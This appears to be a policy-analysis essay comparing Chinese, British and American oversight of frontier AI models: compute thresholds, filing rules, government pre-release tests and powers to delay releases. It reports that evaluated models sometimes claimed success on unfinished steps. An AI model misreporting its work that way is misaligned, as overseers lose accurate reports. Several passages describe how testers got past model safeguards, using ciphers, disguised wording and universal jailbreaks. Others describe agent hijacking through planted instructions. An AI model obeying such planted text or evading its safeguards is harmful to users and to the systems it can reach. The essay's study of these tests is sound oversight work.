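The CAC may ask models about more than politics. Its test questions are unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out questions about pathogens or malicious software. The published standards give little reason to expect such questions, since they list 31 risks without naming weapons, hacking or loss of control, and the 2025 standard drops an earlier warning about long-term dangers. The 2025 standard also requires inspecting models for backdoors, which is a step towards technical security, but a model without a backdoor could still help a user make a weapon.

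Still, the CAC already has access to every public chatbot before launch, which many governments lack. Bit Wise suggested that this kind of licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. For that, the CAC would need suitable tests, specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and preferably versions of the models without safeguards.

### AISI's first baseline

AISI started with models already in public use. In April 2024 it tested five large language models from major developers. AISI (2024) identified the models only by colour, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that the institute declined to name them or their developers. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model.

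AISI worked with experts to write more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. It compared the models' answers with those of people who had doctorates or relevant work experience, and who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the people. An AI model graded the answers. On a sample that human experts also marked, it accepted a wrong answer as correct less than 1% of the time, but it often disagreed with the experts about which answers were partly right.

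The models were much weaker at hacking. AISI gave them challenges that involved finding hidden data: 83 public ones designed for secondary-school students, 12 designed for university students and ten private ones of its own. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private challenges, which suggests that they had not simply memorised published solutions.

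AISI also tested how well some models could act on their own. It gave them short software tasks, which would take a human expert less than an hour, and long ones, which would take between four and 20 hours. Two of the models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, but none completed a long one. The models often made sensible plans but then failed to check their work, or reported success on steps they had not finished.

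The most worrying results concerned safeguards. When researchers simply asked harmful questions, most of the four models in this test usually refused, although one complied with 28% of the institute's private questions. When they used basic techniques for getting round the safeguards, all four models answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. The techniques did not make the models noticeably less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. A regulator who tested only plainly worded questions would have thought these models far safer than they were.

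However, this exercise is weak evidence for voluntary access. AISI used publicly available models and sent its attacks through the ordinary programming interface, so a well-staffed university could have done much the same without any promise from the companies. By then AISI had also tested one frontier model before its release, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), but the report did not name the model or give the results.

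### Two institutes, two models

The first detailed public results from pre-release testing came later in 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart examined two models together. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers a model released on 22 October, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers one released on 5 December. The institutes ran separate tests, compared each model with similar ones already on sale, and gave the developer their findings before the release.

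| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The third row gives an average score on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the most that people had achieved. The other rows give the share of tasks that a model completed.

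On hacking, the two governments' results disagreed about both models. The American tests put Sonnet slightly behind the best comparison model, while the British tests put it ahead. The American tests put o1 ahead, and the British tests put it behind. Some of these gaps mean very little, since 32.5% and 35% of 40 challenges are 13 and 14. But the results show that a government's opinion of a model can depend on whose tasks it uses. In the American tests, o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could.

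The British scores show that much also depends on the testers' skill. In November, none of the four models in the Sonnet test scored above 36% on apprentice-level tasks. In December, the same four models were compared with o1, and the best of them scored 46% on challenges that the institutes described in the same terms. That model's score had risen by at least ten points in about a month. AISI may have improved the software the models worked through, or given them more attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the testers have not yet found the best way to use a model. AISI admitted in October 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure the most that a motivated attacker could get out of one.

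The governments knew more about the models' abilities in biology than they published. The US institute found that Sonnet usually fell well short of human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given specialised software. AISI also tested both models on biology but withheld its findings. For o1, the American testers had help from the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Few companies could assemble such a group, which supports the claim that state testers have knowledge that developers lack.

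Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The US institute bypassed them in most cases using publicly known techniques, and the British one could do so routinely. The o1 exercise did not cover safeguards.

Limited access made the results less certain. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that they had had little time for testing, so users would probably find better ways to use the model and defeat its safeguards. They had also spent much less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person for the same work, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more from it. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults but thought a better-prepared version might have scored higher on many tests.

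These models are now only of historical interest. The AI Security Institute later reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of human experience.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026 AISI was measuring whether a model could attack an entire company network. Its researchers use cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks and defences. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route into the network.

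AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber test with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

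AISI's researchers also saw the models behave in new ways, forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. No developer has to run a test that would reveal such behaviour, and a question bank could not have revealed it.

The test conditions favoured the models. Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence of what the model can do to a well-built but undefended network when its safeguards are off, but it does not establish that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

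At the median price, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000. Almost all the effort went into building the range, which AISI had done before it received the model, so four days of access were enough to produce such an informative result. But two models have now solved every completed run. AISI can still use Zero Energy to compare their speed and cost, but not to measure how much harder a network they could defeat. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has to keep building new tests to learn as much about each new model as it did about earlier ones.

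AISI's knowledge is also uneven across companies. All three models in its report came from OpenAI, and it wrote only that it expected to test other companies' models in future.

### The developer knew first

OpenAI had warned of this danger while Astra was still in development, saying that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's rules, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level, as OODA Loop reported, and AISI's findings in December supported that rating.

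This sequence supports the advocates of disclosure. The 2023 rules did not require OpenAI to publish its assessment, but Executive Order 14110 did require companies to report this kind of test result to the government. An official who read the assessment in September would have known the most important fact about the model more than two months before AISI's report appeared. AISI may have known it before publishing, but the developer could test the model while it was still being built.

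Yet an official could not have known in September how far to trust the rating. A company might exaggerate a model's power to impress customers, or understate it to avoid the stronger safeguards that a high rating requires. AISI had no model to sell, and it used a network that OpenAI had not designed. Its tests also measured the cost of an attack, which defenders need to know because far more people can afford a $168 attack than a $1 million one. A result from one simulated network does not prove that a model can defeat "many" real systems, so AISI's result supports OpenAI's rating without fully confirming it.

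A government learns more about a finished model's abilities from its own experiments than from a developer's report, provided that its testers can switch off the safeguards. The report still helps testers decide where to look. It is nearly indispensable for learning about training plans and the protection of model weights, because testers who can only use a model cannot discover either. Britain learned the most about dangerous abilities, judging by the public evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The United States may have learned as much about plans and security from its survey, but BIS has given outsiders no way to check.

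### What would settle the argument

The American submissions would be the most useful new evidence. The legal condition for releasing them is strict, and the locations of computing clusters and security details should probably stay secret anyway. But there is less reason to withhold a company's test results for a 2024 model, because newer models overtook it long ago.

Researchers should look first for any model that a government institute tested and whose developer also reported its own test results. If the company described a danger sooner or more fully than the institute did, that would strongly support compulsory disclosure. The case for relying on company reports would be much weaker if the company ran easy tests and reported nothing alarming, but the institute then found serious weaknesses. The submissions would also show whether BIS learned about unannounced training runs.

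Independent testers could examine the same Chinese model before and after its filing, using hacking and biology tests like AISI's and removing the safeguards where possible. If only the political answers had changed, the review had probably done nothing about the other dangers. Testing only the finished model might show that a dangerous model had passed, but not whether officials had failed to look for the danger or had found it and accepted the model. To settle that, the CAC would have to publish its questions and at least some of its results.

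## Which developers and models each design reached

Each design missed some of the most capable models, though not always the same ones. Executive Order 14110 required a company to report on a model only if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. China's rules had no minimum size, but they applied only to services for the public in mainland China. AISI could test whichever models their developers agreed to provide.

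### The American thresholds

The Biden administration set reporting thresholds for models and for the computing clusters that train them. A general model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

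These numbers substituted for a definition that nobody could apply in advance, whereas a developer can calculate the operations fairly accurately before training starts. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, works in many contexts, and can do something seriously dangerous or could after easy modification. A model could still qualify if its safeguards made it refuse to discuss weapons. The biological threshold fits the definition poorly, since a protein model neither learns from broad data nor works in many contexts, but the order applied the threshold to "any model" of that kind.

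A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

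6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta had no duty to report on one of the most capable open-weight models of its time. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

A cluster exactly at the threshold could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the theoretical speed, which is plausible for a large run, the same number of operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At that speed, the cluster could train the Llama model in 11 days.

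Such a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading training chips of 2023. But a company with only 25,000 could have reached 10^26 in just under four months at the same 40%. Cluster reports would therefore have missed some places where someone could train a covered model, and officials would have depended on the developer to report any training run there.

### The models of 2023 and 2024

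As far as outsiders can tell, no model released in 2023 or 2024 crossed the general US threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) found that no publicly known model had done so, although one appeared to exceed the biological threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, lists GPT-4 in its *Data on AI Models* database as the first model at the scale of 10^25 operations. It also puts Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra above 10^25, well below the general US threshold.

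xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. It came out a month after President Trump revoked the order. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so an earlier model may have exceeded that threshold without anyone outside the company knowing.

The order reached further than the release dates suggest, because companies also had to report ongoing and planned training. xAI must have done most of its work on Grok 3 while the order was in force, and other developers may have told BIS about runs they finished later. The threshold made sense as a way to get early notice of the models of 2025, but it gave officials almost no right to information about the models people were already using.

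This helps explain why voluntary testing mattered so much in the United States. If the estimates are right, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the American and British institutes tested in late 2024, both fell below the threshold, so Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to report their own results for them. The Commerce Department could examine the models because both companies had agreed to it.

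A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The paper forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then, and a regulator would have to read reports on all of them or raise the threshold.

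### Frontier models below the line

Conversely, a developer may advance the frontier with fewer operations than the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

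Kaplan credited algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more ability out of the same number of operations. Some of that ability comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One later stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on the pretraining measure but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran the tests with different settings.

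When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and Epoch AI thinks it was a reasonable proxy for capability then. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Counting only the smaller model's training leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. The American order partly addressed this problem by requiring companies to report the larger model even if they never released it.

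Training a model with a very large number of operations doesn't guarantee that it will be the best. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Anthropic's disclosure is weaker evidence against the threshold than it first appears, because Kaplan wrote about "most" Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, made a reasoned guess that Fable and Mythos had probably used more than 10^26 operations and that several of the Opus models had used less. If he is right, the 2023 threshold would have covered the model that alarmed the US government in June 2026 but missed other models near the frontier that were trained with less compute.

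Defenders of the order have a better argument, that 10^26 was only a starting point. The Biden administration told the Commerce Secretary to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. The figures in the order applied only until the secretary defined those conditions. The secretary could have lowered the threshold to 10^25, which would have covered GPT-4, or perhaps added a condition based on test results.

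The department did not use its power to move the threshold to cover more models, and its proposed rule of September 2024 kept the figure of 10^26. Officials would also have needed evidence that smaller models had become dangerous, but companies did not have to report on those models. Test results from AISI or its American counterpart could have provided that evidence, so the power to move the threshold was more useful to a government that also tested models.

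Any new definition of which models to cover would have had drawbacks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and combining it with other measures as the technology changes. This approach seems right for a reporting duty, since a company that reports a harmless model loses only some staff time.

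California has kept the US compute threshold but applies it to developers. Its law SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. A firm that trains one such model is therefore still covered even if its other models fall below the threshold. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's technology department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. In November 2026, a state report proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

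### Public services in China

Chinese filing applies to any public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, so small developers may have to file as well as large ones. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the Chinese registries up to November 2025. They include a civil engineering model from Tongji University, five medical assistants from public hospitals, customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks, and an entry from Tesla. In the US, BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies.

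There are fewer new models than records, because some records are for applications that use a model someone else has already filed. These applications go through a lighter, local procedure called registration (*dengji*). Dozens of cities also encourage companies to file by paying them 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and Qian warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation. The subsidies probably improve coverage, but they also give officials more unremarkable models to review.

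The Chinese central government counted companies that sell access through a programming interface as service providers, which closed one possible gap, but it left a larger gap by exempting anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Qian lists internal corporate use, military research and overseas operations among the activities outside the system. A company could train the most capable model in China and use it to design the next one without filing either model. The American order would have required a report in the same situation if the model was large enough.

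The CAC's power to have foreign services blocked lets it decide whether Chinese users can reach an American model, but gives it no way to make the American developer submit that model for testing.

The registries also mostly miss new versions of filed models. Qian found that they record general model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, made when the company first filed. The many new models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025, including several with much stronger reasoning, appear in the registry only as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Officials had intended one of the registries to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, and only between 2022 and 2023.

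The CAC may know more than it publishes. Article 17 requires providers to file modifications as well as new algorithms, and lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise thought that officials stayed in touch with companies after launch. But the CAC seems unlikely to review every version fully. Qian puts the usual time from filing to acceptance at two to five months, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3. Officials may have reviewed R1 unusually quickly, but the registry fits better with DeepSeek having relied on the earlier filing to launch it.

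### Models that anyone can download

China's filing rule covers services offered to the mainland public. A developer that only uploads open weights to an international website is arguably not providing such a service, so it may not need to file. The leading Chinese developers also run chatbots at home and have to file those. But a programmer outside China can download the weights, train away the safeguards that the CAC reviewed and run the modified model without any contact with Chinese regulators.

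The rules do apply to people in China who build public services on those weights. Qian found a surge in registered applications about three months after R1's release and a surge in newly developed models after about six months, which fits reports of companies rushing to adopt DeepSeek. The registries therefore probably contain many services based on R1, although R1 has no entry of its own.

The American order required US developers to report models above the threshold, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. A company that downloaded a finished Chinese model did not have to report it, because the company had not trained it.

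### Who let the British test

AISI could in principle choose any model to test, including an efficient one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but it depended on the cooperation of the ten companies that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley. Most were American and none was Chinese, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had made no commitment to AISI.

Participation was uneven even among those ten. Anthropic, for example, provided a model before release in 2024 but declined to submit its latest one in September 2026. The cooperating companies are among the most important in the world, so a short list can still cover much of the frontier. But AISI cannot count on testing any particular model, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

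Open-weight models are a partial exception, because AISI can download them without asking anyone. Its researchers can also remove these models' refusals themselves, whereas they would need the developer's help to do this to a closed American model. They could probably test a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than the CAC does through an ordinary test account. But they would have to wait until the developer published the weights, and by then nobody could recall the copies.

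### Foreign customers of American clouds

The United States had also planned to learn about foreign developers through cloud providers. Many companies rent computing power from these providers instead of buying chips, and the largest providers are American. The Biden administration told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The report would have to name the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and the department was also to propose rules for checking the identities of the resellers' customers.

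This plan relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions in a national emergency, rather than on the Defense Production Act. It also built on an order Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

Until the department set its own criteria, a training run would count only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the size threshold. A foreign customer could have avoided a report by using a smaller cluster for longer, though many customers' runs would have fallen below the operations threshold anyway. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts that run at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold, so the reporting rule would have missed V3 even if DeepSeek had trained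 it in an American data centre. The reporting rule also would not have covered a developer that used its own chips or rented from a Chinese provider.

BIS proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 but had not issued a final version when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later. American cloud providers never had to file these reports under the order, and the compulsory 2024 survey was the only part of its reporting system that BIS put into practice.

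| Arrangement | Who was covered | When | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting on general models | Companies training or planning a covered model | Survey in January 2024; order revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations |
| US reporting on biological models | Companies training or planning a covered model | As above | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences |
| US reporting on clusters | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a covered cluster | As above | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with a network above 100 gigabits per second |
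| US cloud reports | American cloud providers with foreign customers | Proposed January 2024; not final when the order ended | More than 10^26 operations on a cluster of threshold size |
| US voluntary testing | OpenAI and Anthropic at first | From August 2024 | The company's agreement |
| Chinese filing | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | From August 2023 | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, whatever the model's size |
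| British voluntary testing | Three companies at first, then ten | From June 2023; extended in November 2023 | AISI's choice of model and the company's consent |

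## Whether a government could delay, change or stop a release

A developer may want to release a model that officials have examined and object to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers argued that testing means little unless a regulator can then keep the product off the market. But OpenAI and AISI report that government testers found faults and engineers repaired them, although no official could require the repairs.

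The two views differ most over corrections that would be burdensome for the developer. A company will usually fix a flaw in its safeguards if the work takes a day, because the flaw is bad for its customers too. It has much less reason to agree if the fix would take six months or make the model noticeably worse. How burdensome the accepted changes were therefore matters as much as how many there were.

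### Baidu's five and a half months

The Chinese search company Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023, according to The Malaysian Insight's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival to public* (2023). At first only a limited number of people could use it. Baidu received the authorities' approval on 30 August and opened the chatbot to everyone the next day, 168 days after the unveiling.

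The new filing system can explain only the last 16 days of Baidu's wait, because the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, 152 days into it. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023), a Reuters report, mentions "regulatory setbacks" without explaining them. It adds that Baidu, Alibaba and others had launched dozens of models but held back public chatbots until Beijing finished its rules and approved their products. The companies were evidently unwilling to risk a public release without official approval, even before the filing system existed. This supports the sceptics' view that much of the government's leverage came from the state's wider power.

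The delay also applied to the chatbot more than to the underlying model. While it waited, Baidu built Ernie into its search engine and other products. But the delay limited how much user feedback it received. Its chairman, Robin Li, said opening the bot would bring in feedback from hundreds of millions of people, which Baidu could use to improve the model, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023).

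News reports disagree about how many companies the authorities approved in the first group. TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023) names three: Baidu, Baichuan and Zhipu AI. The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie Bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023) refers to Baidu and three others. Either way, several competitors opened at about the same time, so none had a long head start.

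Officials can delay a chatbot without changing it, so the wait alone is not evidence that they influenced how Baidu built it. The bot's answers are better evidence, since it gave the news agency AFP state-approved replies to taboo questions and sometimes refused to respond when AFP tried it soon after it opened, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023). But Baidu had censored search results for years, so it may have built in most of this before any official saw the bot. Measuring the review's own effect would require comparing the March version with the August one.

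### Waiting, correction and refusal in China

Later applicants have faced a more regular wait. Qian reports that the review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that uses an existing model without modifying it, though individual cases vary a good deal. A company can submit a model only after it finishes developing it, so the review comes after the company has spent the development money and while competitors are advancing their own products.

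A five-month delay is a real setback in such a fast-moving industry, but it mainly affects a company's first filing. Later versions mostly do not appear in the registries, so a developer with an accepted model can probably release an improved one without waiting as long again. The CAC therefore has the most leverage over a company entering the market, and less over an established developer whose newest model may be far more capable than the one officials reviewed.

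The authorities do not publish refusals, and Bit Wise names no model that they finally rejected. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed the filing, which leaves roughly 168 without acceptance. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had been accepted, more than 100 other models also lacked acceptance. Some of their developers were presumably still waiting, while others may have sold only to businesses or given up, so the estimate does not show how many models the CAC stopped.

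Bit Wise also suggests that the filing system may lead companies to change their release plans rather than their models. A developer could concentrate on business customers, where the requirements are lighter, or launch abroad first while it waits for the CAC. In both cases Chinese consumers would get the product later or not at all, and officials would have no influence over the version sold elsewhere.

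Corrections are better documented than refusals. The Hangzhou company that failed its first audit had to change its model and spent months doing so, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described repeated rounds of retraining as normal. The effort involved suggests that the government got companies to do more than they would have done anyway. However, these corrections concerned political content, and nobody outside the CAC knows whether it has ever delayed a model because the model could help hackers.

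Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect, which is the closest known case of action against unfiled services. Because Apple controlled the store, officials could work through one company instead of pursuing a hundred developers, some of them perhaps abroad.

### Faults found by voluntary testers

*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relays a *Financial Times* report that developers wanted to know how long tests by Britain's AISI would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests. They also urged AISI to work faster.

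Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that AISI was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said that companies should deal with any risks the tests revealed before launch. The government expected this of companies but set no deadline and did not define a serious risk. Three months after Bletchley, the government and the companies had still not agreed on the purpose of the test results.

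Yet the complaint is also mild evidence that the tests had some influence on the companies, since a developer that felt entirely free to ignore AISI would have had little reason to ask it to hurry. Some developers may have felt that launching during a government test would look bad, even though it was legal.

Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported that AISI was then testing Google's Gemini Ultra, among other models, and had set aside £1 million for tests of jailbreaking and spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular victim. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test later told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. Google therefore had no finding to act on, so the case does not show whether it would have delayed the release. TIME concluded in January 2025 that AISI had not yet proved it could use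 its tests to make models safer.

Much better evidence came later that year. From May 2025 AISI attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week, and the testing continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

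AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. One group of faults let harmful material enter or leave the system without passing through moderation. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings along the way, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

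The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites on a user's behalf. CAISI at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

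CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released version, so customers were already using the product when OpenAI made the repair. OpenAI describes AISI's work as continuous and not tied to any one launch. Continuous testing probably gives testers more chances to get faults repaired than a single examination before release, but it means the company never has to delay a release until the testers are satisfied.

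Anthropic also changed its safeguards after AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that users could evade the classifiers with ciphers, disguised wording and other methods. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic then altered the system's architecture and improved particular filters. Changing an architecture usually takes more work than patching it, so this may be one of the more demanding corrections that voluntary testing has produced.

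These accounts come mainly from the companies, which have an interest in looking cooperative, but the governments have endorsed them. NIST wrote that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's research. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

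Widespread vulnerabilities also complicate the case for a power to refuse releases. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found them in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a regulator who refused every model with a known weakness would have approved none of those systems. The report also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of harmful request. To use the power sensibly, officials would have to decide how much effort an attack should take before a model is acceptable, and AISI could help them measure that effort.

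### A search for postponed launches

Neither AISI nor any developer appears to have announced that a British finding postponed a launch. This is only limited evidence that none did, because AISI often keeps its results private and does not say whether a company acted on them. If AISI helped a developer find a serious problem, the developer could postpone an unannounced launch without outsiders noticing.

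*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers the most systematic evidence, although it was designed to answer a different question. It examined 375 releases and found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of them (about 26) in Britain relative to the United States. Across Britain and the EU, it tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It names no delay caused by an AISI test, but its figures compare release dates between countries, so they would not capture a model that a company postponed everywhere because of a British finding.

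Data protection laws have evidently kept some products out of Britain for a time, although legislators didn't have weapons or cyberattacks in mind when they wrote them. There is no known case of AISI delaying a launch. This contrast is a difficulty for supporters of purely voluntary testing. Companies take account of a regulator that can penalise them, even when nobody has asked them to wait.

A developer can also avoid an unwelcome result from British testing by not submitting its model. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

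### What a worrying report triggered in Washington

The Biden administration attached no automatic consequence to a report of dangerous test results, so officials would have needed a different legal power to hold back a model.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum of July 2024, concluded that the government could not track and license frontier models under existing law, but that several existing powers might achieve part of this.

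Another part of the Defense Production Act, Title I, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for the national defence. In theory, officials could have reserved advanced chips for companies that met safety conditions, or ordered a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The memorandum described this as unlikely and as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the related power to prioritise contracts, but to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to prevent production. Controlling chips would also have done more to slow the training of the next model than to stop the launch of a finished one.

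Export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, was the more practical choice. But officials could not use it just to keep a model from American customers. It also generally does not cover software published for anyone to use, so it would have been a poor way to stop a company from putting a model's weights on the internet.

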